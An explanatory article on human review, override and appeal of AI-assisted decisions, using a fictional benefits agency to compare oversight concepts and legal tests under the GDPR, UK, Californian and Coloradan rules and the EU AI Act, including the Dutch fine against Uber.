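# Human control over AI-assisted decisions: review, override, moderation, appeal and the limits of AI as a source of information

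## What it means for a person to control an AI decision

Human control over AI-assisted decisions is the ability of people to examine, change, refuse or reverse decisions made using an AI system. Public authorities use such systems to assess benefit claims, banks to approve credit, employers to sort applicants and hospitals to read scans. Many laws and statements of AI principles require that a person stay in control of the result, which they usually call "human oversight" or "human review". Most of the difficulty with this requirement is in deciding who should control what, and when.

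An *output* is the score, ranking, recommendation, summary or answer that an AI system produces. A *decision* is the act that changes someone's position, such as a refusal, a dismissal or the removal of a post. An output may lead directly to a decision, or a person may consider the output and then decide. Courts do not always separate outputs from decisions this clearly.

### One claim, from data to appeal

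A fictional benefits agency handles 10,000 claims a month. A model compares each claim with payroll records and recommends paying or suspending it. In a typical month, it recommends paying 9,500 claims and suspending 500. Five caseworkers serve as reviewers, the people who examine outputs before or after they take effect.

One of the 500 claims belongs to a cleaner whose employer pays her every four weeks. She has thirteen paydays a year, and two fell in March this year. The payroll data for March therefore show twice her usual wage, far more than she declared. The AI system's output is a recommendation to suspend her payment. A caseworker sees the two conflicting figures and can approve the suspension, reject it or telephone the employer. If the caseworker approves the suspension, that decision stops the payment. The cleaner then gets a letter telling her about the suspension, the reason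 for it and her right to appeal within a month. On appeal, a second official or a tribunal can restore the payment and order the arrears to be paid.

People can act at every one of these points, including some that are not review. Somebody chose the payroll feed and left out the length of the pay period, and somebody set the score above which the model recommends suspension. The caseworker can *override* the output, which means making a different decision from the one it recommends. The tribunal also overrides the output when it reverses a decision based on it. If the caseworkers reject 25 of the 500 recommended suspensions, their *override rate* on those outputs is 5 per cent.

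The cleaner has far fewer chances to intervene. She declares her income at the start and can then do nothing until the letter arrives. The caseworker controls the output if she is free to depart from it. The cleaner, as the affected person, controls what the agency does to her if she can find out about it, object to it and have it undone. An agency can provide one kind of control without the other. It may have conscientious reviewers but no working appeal, or it may suspend claims automatically but restore them within a day of a complaint. Most discussion concerns the reviewer. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) remark in *Humanwashing* that writers rarely apply the phrase "in the loop" to the people about whom a system decides.

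### In the loop and on the loop

With a *human in the loop*, a person must act before each decision takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes a similar distinction and adds a class for systems that run without direct human input.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the difference between a person in the loop and a person on the loop is causal, not a matter of distance as the prepositions suggest. No decision comes out without the contribution of a person in the loop, whereas a person on the loop can divert decisions that come out by default. Baum and Laux think that older scales, which rank automation by degree, miss this difference in kind between two neighbouring levels. At the lower level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human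 approves, while at the next it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time.

For suspensions, the agency could adopt an approval rule, which stops a payment only after a caseworker has approved, or a veto rule, which stops it after five days unless a caseworker has objected. Caseworkers might see the same file and screen under both rules, and the results might also be the same in an ordinary week. But if three of the five caseworkers fall ill, a backlog builds up and payments continue under the approval rule, while under the veto rule the agency suspends every claimant whose file nobody opened in time.

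The agency can use different arrangements for different decisions. Requiring approval for all 10,000 claims would give each caseworker 100 a day over twenty working days, which leaves less than five minutes for each. The agency could instead require approval only for suspensions, giving each caseworker five a day, and let payments go out under looser monitoring. Baum and Laux make a similar point about cars, where one driver can be in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the choice of route.

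They also count as "on the loop" some people who never handle individual cases. An auditor who reads last week's logs is too late to prevent a payment from being stopped that week, but she can change how the system treats later claims. A manager who sets the suspension threshold in advance affects how the system treats every claim, even though he doesn't see the claims themselves.

Being in the loop does not guarantee real control. A caseworker who must click "approve" is in the loop even if she approves everything unread, but Baum and Laux deny that this counts as oversight. One cause of such approval is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it, or to miss what it fails to flag. Researchers have measured this bias in radiologists, among others. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor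 (EDPS) considers a process in effect automated when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It cites Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 began using a tool to sort people by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool.

Wilson and colleagues would prefer to drop the loop metaphor altogether. A remotely operated robot has a real loop, since information flows from its sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to its motors, but a benefit decision does not flow back to the payroll office that supplied the data. They call the use of "human in the loop" to reassure people "humanwashing", after greenwashing. This seems fair as a complaint about marketing, but the loop terms are still useful for one narrow purpose, specifying what happens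 when the person does nothing.

### Where the requirement comes from

Doubts about human oversight are older than the requirement for it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers of process plants and flight decks automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. The operator's skills decay because she no longer uses them. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. More fundamentally, Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for the operator to check that the computer is doing the job well, when it was installed because it does the job better than she does.

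The argument applies only partly to the benefits agency. The caseworker cannot recompute the model's score, and if the agency bought the model because it distrusted her judgement, it is odd to use her judgement to check the model. But she can phone the employer and learn something that isn't in the model's data. Bainbridge's argument is strongest when the person and the machine work from the same information.

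The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once launched. Campaigners and many governments held that humans must stay in control of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Veluwenkamp (2022) notes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the term has since spread to many other fields, where its purpose is to prevent responsibility gaps, or situations where no moral agent is responsible for what a system has done.

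In European civilian policy, the idea became known as "human agency and oversight". It is the first of seven requirements in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an independent expert group. The guidelines list both loop types among the ways to achieve it. They place redress for people harmed by a system under a separate requirement, accountability, so they too distinguish the reviewer's control from the affected person's. The guidelines were not binding, but the EU AI Act refers to them in its preamble and adds a binding oversight duty for high-risk systems.

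### Tracking and tracing

The weapons debate lacked an account of what would make control meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person in the loop cannot be enough, because that person may only have to press a button when a light comes on. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action when it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this mechanism beyond the individual mind to include operators, software and screens, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

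The first is *tracking*. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test is counterfactual, and they adapt it from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For the benefits claim, where the proper reason to suspend is that the claimant has no entitlement, it comes to this:

- If the claimant were not entitled, the agency would suspend the claim.
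- If the claimant were entitled, the agency would not suspend it.

The model fails the second line because it responds to the number of paydays in a calendar month, and so recommends suspension even though the cleaner is entitled. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A good record is therefore weak evidence of tracking, since the agency's model could be right about nearly everyone with a monthly salary.

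The condition applies to the whole arrangement, including the people in it, so a caseworker who calls the employer restores tracking for this claim. A payroll feed that recorded pay periods would restore it for every similar claim. The EDPS recommends a third route when income records conflict with declared income, in which the system alerts a human operator and, where necessary, hands the case over.

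The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons the system should respond to. Parliament may want every entitled person to be paid, while a manager wants to cut spending. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the uncomfortable consequence that a system can be under meaningful human control and serve a bad purpose. An agency head who knew about the paydays and let the suspensions continue in order to save money would be both in control and culpable.

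The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. Suppose the supplier's engineer knows how the model counts paydays but regards suspensions as the agency's business, while the caseworker knows that she will answer for the suspension but trusts the income figure. The condition is not met, because neither person has both kinds of understanding.

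That person need not be present at the moment of decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander may control a weapon through decisions made well beforehand, unlike some critics of autonomous weapons, who insist that a human operator initiate each attack. But the commander must actually be able to understand the weapon's limits, and a procedure that only requires her to understand them is not enough. By the same reasoning, a head of service who had studied how the model treats irregular pay and accepted responsibility for the result could satisfy tracing for all 10,000 claims, while five caseworkers who just clicked through the files might not satisfy it for any of them.

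### Three reasons, and the designs they call for

People want human control for different reasons. In the weapons debate, for example, opponents objected that machines would make mistakes in applying the laws of war, that letting a machine decide who lives or dies is wrong in principle, and that nobody would be answerable afterwards. Wilson and colleagues cite a similar list by the philosopher Eggert (compliance, dignity, responsibility) and find the same concerns in healthcare, finance and transport.

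If the aim is fewer errors, the agency should involve people only where they improve the results. Suppose caseworkers cancel 30 suspensions in a month, of which 10 were wrong and 20 were sound. They have corrected 10 errors and introduced 20, so their review has added 10 errors overall. If reducing errors is all that matters, the agency should retrain the caseworkers or stop the review.

The answer is different if the purpose of review is to protect dignity. If a person should not lose her income without another person having considered her case, the review must stay even when it adds errors, and a more accurate model does not remove the need for it. This concern hardly applies to the 9,500 payments, since few people feel wronged when they are paid without anyone reading their file. It is also doubtful how far an argument about killing applies to suspending a benefit that a tribunal can restore.

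Responsibility requires someone with understanding and power, who may be far removed from individual files. Extra reviewers can weaken responsibility if each assumes that another has checked. An agency that promises "human control" without saying which of these aims it has in mind can easily build the wrong thing, such as a click on every file, which takes a lot of time and may serve none of them.

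### The moral crumple zone

A poorly designed review role can also harm the reviewer. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator for the behaviour of an automated system she had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident primarily to human error. Elish does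 not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the focus on them drew attention away from the designers of the control room and from managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

The caseworker is in a similar position if the agency gives her a screen that does not show pay periods and less than five minutes per file. When the cleaner falls behind with her rent and a newspaper calls, the agency can truthfully reply that a member of staff approved the suspension. The caseworker's signature identifies someone to blame, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say tracing also requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm. Wilson and colleagues quote the harsher view of Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the damage. Still,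 a reviewer who had the records, enough time and the authority to refuse deserves blame if she did not look.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. It proposes spreading oversight over at least three layers: people who correct single outputs, people who watch the system's behaviour over many cases and can have it redesigned, and people who enforce the rules. The payday error shows why the first layer is not enough. A caseworker who spots it can correct one claim, but the model will keep flagging other people who are paid every four weeks until somebody with authority over the payroll feed adds the pay period.

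## When the law treats an AI output as the decision

Many legal duties apply only if the AI system, rather than a person, counts as having made the decision, and lawmakers define this very differently. Some laws apply only when no person takes any real part in the decision, while others apply whenever the AI output makes more than a trivial difference to the result.

Three suspensions at the fictional agency illustrate the distinctions. In the first, the system stops the cleaner's payment and nobody looks at her file. In the second, a caseworker approves the same suspension without opening the file. In the third, the model flags the claim of a porter with an undeclared second job, and the caseworker suspends his payment only after telephoning the second employer, who confirms the wages.

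### "Based solely on automated processing"

The narrowest test is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The lawyer Thomas Helbing explains in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* that this right works as a ban in practice, because the person doesn't have to invoke it. The ban doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the decision.

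Granting a benefit has a legal effect, just as stopping one does. The 9,500 monthly payments that no caseworker reads are therefore also solely automated decisions, and the agency needs a law that authorises them.

Article 22 clearly covers the cleaner's suspension when nobody looks at it. It does not cover the porter's, because the caseworker established the facts for herself and could have decided either way. It is less clear whether it covers a suspension that a caseworker approves without reading. The literal meaning of "solely" excludes that case, since a person took part. Helbing rejects that reading and argues that a person with real authority to decide must actually intervene, so a purely formal confirmation is not enough.

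The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case that drivers brought against the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber argued that it had a human in the loop, but the court found on the facts that the reviews were "only a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. On this interpretation, Article 22 still covers the cleaner's suspension when the caseworker approves it without reading it.

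### A score can be the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 in another way, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and supplies this score to banks and other businesses. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, known as OQ, after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. When OQ asked what data it held, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined how it calculated such scores, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

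The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The bank would then owe the applicant an explanation it could not give because it did not have the formula, while SCHUFA, which had the formula, would not have to explain anything to her.

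The ruling would matter most to the benefits agency if it bought its risk scores from another company. Suppose a data company scores each claim for the risk of overpayment, and caseworkers suspend almost everyone above a certain score. By the court's reasoning, the company makes a decision when it calculates the score, even though the agency sends the suspension letter. This is an extrapolation, because the ruling concerned contracts and a state benefit is not one. If the agency runs its own model, the ruling changes less, because the agency is responsible for both the score and the suspension.

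The court did not specify how much reliance is "strong". A low override rate, such as the 5 per cent in the example, is not enough to show it, because caseworkers who check every file would produce the same rate if the model were usually right. Suppose 30 of the 500 recommendations are wrong. If all 25 overrides fall on those 30, the caseworkers are examining the claims and agreeing with most outputs. If they override at random, they will catch one or two of the 30, and the model is in effect deciding. A regulator would need to reopen a sample of files to tell which is happening.

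### "Meaningful involvement" in the UK and California

Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026, define a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If a caseworker approves a cleaner's suspension without reading it, the decision is therefore still solely automated under the statute itself. Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

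At the same time, Parliament relaxed the rules on what organisations may automate. They can now rely on their "legitimate interests" to make automated decisions, provided that they tell people about the decisions and let them contest the decisions and obtain human review. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, explains that EU law does not allow organisations to rely on legitimate interests for this purpose. A British agency therefore risks less by admitting that a decision is automated. The details are still unsettled. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, put its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), out for consultation on 31 March 2026. It intends to withdraw the previous version once it has finalised the new one, which will also inform a statutory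 code of practice.

California's privacy regulations cover technology that "replaces or substantially replaces" human decision-making, and businesses must comply with them from 1 January 2027. The regulations define substantial replacement as using an output to make a decision without human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if they can interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. This is close to the British position, although "substantially" seems broader than "solely". An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, which might have included the porter's suspension. The California Privacy Protection Agency dropped that wording in 2025.

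The Californian rules bind businesses, so they could cover a private lender but would not cover a public benefits agency, even if both used the same model and had equally rushed staff.

### The weight of the output

Two other American tests depend on how much the output contributes to the decision. Having a human reviewer does not by itself determine the result, because she may think hard about a case and still base her conclusion mainly on the output.

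Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to treat an AI system as "high-impact" if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The requirements for high-impact systems include testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and a route of appeal. The output is clearly a principal basis for the cleaner's suspension, whether or not a caseworker clicks. In the porter's case, the main basis is what his employer told the caseworker, and the output only prompted her to call. But agencies classify a use of AI, not each claim, so whether the whole system is high-impact would depend on what caseworkers usually do with its recommendations.

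Colorado's test is wider. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The definition has two limbs, and both must hold:

- The output is a "non-de minimis factor" in making the decision, meaning that it is more than trivial.
- The output affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how the decision is made.

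The porter's claim satisfies the first limb, because the caseworker would not have called his employer without the recommendation. It probably also satisfies the second, because without that call his payments would have continued. The case would be harder if the caseworker had been going to examine the claim anyway and found the undeclared job herself, and the model's recommendation matched her conclusion. The list after "including" suggests that recommending an outcome counts as affecting it, although the word "affects" suggests that something must have changed. If courts require such a change, an agency could say of almost any suspension that its caseworker would have decided the same way alone, and a claimant would find that difficult to disprove.

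A test this wide needs many exceptions. The bill excludes calculators, spell-checkers and databases, as well as tools that only summarise information for a reviewer. It also exempts activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, including controls that state or federal law requires, and an agency might argue that its payroll matching is fraud prevention. The bill lists public benefits among the areas it covers, but it defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", which does not clearly describe a benefits office. The cleaner's suspension easily fits the definition of material influence, but the agency could still dispute that the bill applies.

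The Colorado Senate passed the bill by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6 in May 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). It replaces the state's broader 2024 AI law. Developers' duties begin on 1 January 2027. By the same date, the attorney general must make rules on what organisations disclose after an adverse decision and how people can obtain correction and review. These provisions require rules on no other subjects, so the courts may have to decide what "affects" means.

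### Classification by purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, largely regardless of whether a person or the system makes the decision. Systems are high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke those benefits. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission says that human involvement does not remove high-risk status, so an agency cannot avoid the Act by adding a caseworker to the process. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from that status.

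An exception covers systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A tool that sorts incoming letters by subject might qualify. The exception excludes any system that profiles people, and the agency's model almost certainly does this when it uses a claimant's earnings to judge whether she is entitled.

| Test | Cleaner, nobody looks | Cleaner, approved unread | Porter, employer confirms |
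|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, "solely" | Covered | Covered if the approval is a formality | Not covered |
| UK, "no meaningful human involvement" | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| California, "substantially replace" (if a business decided) | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| M-25-21, "principal basis" | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Colorado, "materially influence" (if no exemption applies) | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
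| EU AI Act, intended purpose | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, the cleaner would have to rely mainly on the GDPR, where protection depends on the word "solely".

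### Quasi-automation

A test of this kind gives an organisation an incentive to put a person between the output and the decision. If the agency suspends claims automatically, it needs legal authority and must provide safeguards, but Article 22 does not apply if a caseworker takes the decision. At half a minute a file, one caseworker could approve all 500 suspensions in just over four hours a month, far less time than examining them would take.

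Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people act as a rubber stamp for an otherwise completely automated process. His cases included drivers of self-driving cars, police who search air passengers flagged by a database, and Facebook's content moderators. In each case, a person formally takes part but has little room to change what happens.

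Quasi-automation can leave the affected person worse off than full automation. If the agency admits that its system suspended the cleaner, she can demand that a person review her case. But if it tells her that a member of staff made the decision, she appears to have had that review already, and she cannot see that it took half a minute.

Courts and regulators can disregard symbolic review, as the Amsterdam court did. This remedy is good in law but weak in practice, because somebody first has to find out what happens inside the office. The drivers had to go to court for information about how Uber had decided. Eurofound records that Uber then failed to comply with the judgment, and that the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties in October 2023. Few benefit claimants could pursue an agency for that long. It would help if the agency had to prove that its review was real, using records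 of how long each file was open and what the caseworker consulted.

Wider tests reduce the incentive, but they also remove a reward for doing the job properly. Colorado's definition covers both the porter's suspension and the cleaner's, so the agency gains no exemption by making the phone call. The bill does give people a right to meaningful human review after an adverse decision, but only on request and "to the extent commercially reasonable". The AI Act seems better designed because an agency cannot avoid its duties by adding a reviewer, and one of those duties is to make oversight effective.

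### The Uber fine

The largest fine so far for breaching Article 22 is the €824,990,000 that the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, imposed on Uber in a decision dated 17 August 2026. According to the regulator, no one reviewed the decisions Uber was fined for. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, and CNIL says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the two authorities cooperated throughout.

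Paganini (2026), in *When the Algorithm Fires You*, quotes the Dutch authority's statement on Uber. From 2018 to 2022, Uber used software to track drivers' behaviour and customers' ratings. The software temporarily deactivated a driver's account when it detected possible fraud or ratings that were too low, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. "There was no human assessment here," the authority states. It found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. It added that Uber had since stopped both violations.

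The suspected fraud included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them, as Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Location data cannot always show whether a detour was needless or whether a driver intended to complete a trip. A driver might have taken a detour because a road was closed, just as the cleaner's double wage came from an extra payday.

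Uber rejects the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not make them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. This last claim contradicts the authority's finding about low-rated drivers. Uber also says it ended the temporary fraud suspensions in 2021 and ratings-based deactivations in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). Mills & Reeve reports that the company has appealed.

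If Uber proves that people reviewed the permanent deactivations, the court will still have to consider whether that review was meaningful. The temporary suspensions would also still be at issue. Uber says they were brief, which bears on whether they affected drivers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. CNIL answers that a driver with a blocked account cannot earn anything from the platform. That argument seems right for drivers who live on the income, but weaker when a suspension ends within minutes.

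On the size of the fine, Uber points out that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out everyone it suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published a total, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover of about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is about 1.85 per cent of that turnover, and the legal maximum is 4 per cent.

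Mills & Reeve concludes that companies should keep a human available to step in when people feel that automation has treated them unfairly. This is sensible advice for a British company, which may automate a decision and offer review afterwards. It isn't enough in the EU, where the company would still need one of the three exceptions because the original suspension was automated, even if a person reviews it after a complaint.

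### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to make those exceptions easier to use. The new text would replace the individual's right with a list of conditions under which an organisation may decide by automated means alone. The change is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the law that postponed the AI Act's duties, and PPC Land still described it as a proposal in August 2026.

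The proposed conditions are much the same as today's exceptions, apart from an important change to the exception for contracts. At present, a company that claims an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract is likely to face the objection that a person could have made it. Under the proposal, the company could automate the decision even if a person could make it.

PPC Land says the Uber case would have looked different under this text. That is plausible for the ban itself, since Uber could have argued that it needed to suspend suspected fraudsters to carry out its contracts with drivers. It would still have had to show that the suspensions were necessary, and the finding that it failed to inform drivers rests on a different article. The benefits agency would gain little, because it has no contract with the cleaner and would still need a law to authorise the suspension. Private companies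 would have less reason to employ nominal reviewers if they could openly automate the same decisions, but their customers and workers would more often have to wait until after the decision for human review.

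## What a reviewer needs for the review to count

Several of these laws depend on whether a person's involvement is meaningful, so an agency that employs reviewers needs to know what they must have and do. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a reviewer can do this reliably, and so be effective, only if they meet four conditions: causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions.

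Two articles of the AI Act cover many of the same points. Article 14 covers what a high-risk system must allow its overseers to do, and Article 26 covers the people assigned to oversee it by the "deployer", the organisation using the system.

### The four conditions at the caseworker's desk

*Causal power* means that the reviewer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. When the caseworker rejects a suspension, the cleaner's payment must continue. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to change something, such as a stop button that doesn't work. Managers can also remove this power without changing the software. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers were allowed to change the category, but the EDPS reports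 that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The matching provisions are Article 14(4)(d), on the ability to override, and Article 26(2), which requires that overseers have authority.

*Epistemic access* means that the reviewer knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. The caseworker needs to know that the March figure adds up paydays, that some employers pay every four weeks, and that a telephone call can settle the matter, but she doesn't need to know the model's formula. Without this knowledge, she may approve a wrong suspension even if she has full authority and plenty of time. Reviewers need training as well as the information on the screen. In the Basque Country, police and judges use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner, and the EDPS reports that they often lacked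 the training to interpret its scores. This condition corresponds to Article 14(4)(a) and (c) and to the competence and training requirements in Article 26(2).

*Self-control* means that the reviewer can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. She must be awake, attentive and free to act. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving cars, which may be so dull that any normal person's mind wanders. A caseworker faces the same problem after hours of opening files that are nearly all in order. Sterz and colleagues connect self-control with the provisions on overriding outputs, stopping the system and staying aware of automation bias, but none of these provisions mentions fatigue or boredom.

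*Fitting intentions* means that the reviewer wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other interests. A reviewer may lack these intentions out of malice, as when a racist overseer of a university admissions system marks down every highly ranked applicant of colour. Ordinary incentives can also undermine them. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

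Sterz and colleagues find little in the AI Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, because the Act regulates what people do, not what they want. They point out that its large penalties encourage compliance. But the penalties motivate the organisation, and may do little to motivate a caseworker who is appraised on how many files she clears.

On the account that Sterz and colleagues adopt, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together also make someone morally responsible. An effective reviewer is therefore a morally responsible person with the right intentions. This supports Elish's objection to blaming operators who could not have prevented the harm.

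*Don't blame me* (2026) found, in an experiment involving a drone crash, that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than overseers who had one. Caseworkers whose agency gives them no real choice may similarly stop regarding the decisions as their own, though the finding is about how people felt, not how well they reviewed.

### The five abilities in Article 14

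Article 14(4) is mainly a duty on the system's supplier, which the Act calls the provider. In the consolidated text of July 2026, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies. The supplier would have to explain that the agency's model ignores pay periods, and caseworkers would need some way to notice that suspensions jump in months with an extra payday.
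- (b) Remain aware of automation bias. The article asks for awareness only, so a supplier might argue that a warning in the manual is enough.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 could mean an 80 per cent chance of overpayment, or that the claim looks riskier than 80 per cent of the others, and these call for very different responses.
- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The caseworker could put the recommendation aside and decide the claim from the cleaner's payslips.
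- (e) Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a factory robot, the safe state is usually to stop moving. If the benefits model stops, the agency must already have decided whether payments continue or stop with it, and for claimants only the former is safe.

Sterz and colleagues criticise this list as a loose collection. It mixes concrete items, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as "understand", and it mentions automation bias, which is only one of many psychological effects that can mislead a reviewer. They add that the list never mentions the system's input. That omission matters most in the cleaner's case, because the model's recommendation follows reasonably from a misleading income figure. A caseworker could fully understand the output and still not see what was wrong.

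The European Commission's *Article 26* partly fills this gap. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. But this duty falls on the agency as a whole and does not entitle the caseworker to see the payroll records. Article 26(2) also requires the agency to choose reviewers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support, so it could not assign the suspensions to a temporary clerk just because that clerk was free.

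Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, as the Act defines it, it must inform the provider and the regulator and suspend use. The caseworker who notices the payday pattern cannot take these steps alone, so she needs a manager who will listen to her.

### Two reviewers for a biometric match

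Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The benefit of a second person depends on the two checking the match "separately". Suppose each reviewer alone would miss one wrong match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 25. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and always follows it, the pair will still miss one in five. The article doesn't say whether the second reviewer may know the first one's answer, but a deployer that wants the lower error rate should keep it from her.

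The rule need not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these fields can lead to arrest or detention, so this exception may remove the second reviewer from the cases where a mistake would harm an innocent person most.

### Colorado's and California's definitions

Colorado's bill describes the reviewer's conduct more closely than the AI Act does. Under the Colorado General Assembly's definition of "meaningful human review", the deployer must designate someone with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also meet four requirements:

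- She considers relevant, available primary evidence. The cleaner's payslip would count, while the model's summary of her earnings would not. The word "available" leaves it unclear whether the reviewer has to telephone an employer when the file contains no payslip.
- She has training in how to conduct the review. Knowing benefits law may not be enough.
- She "does not default to the system output".
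- She has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors behind it. The developer may keep its source code, model weights and other trade secrets to itself. Being told that "payroll earnings" are an input would not help the cleaner much, but an honest account of limitations should mention irregular paydays.

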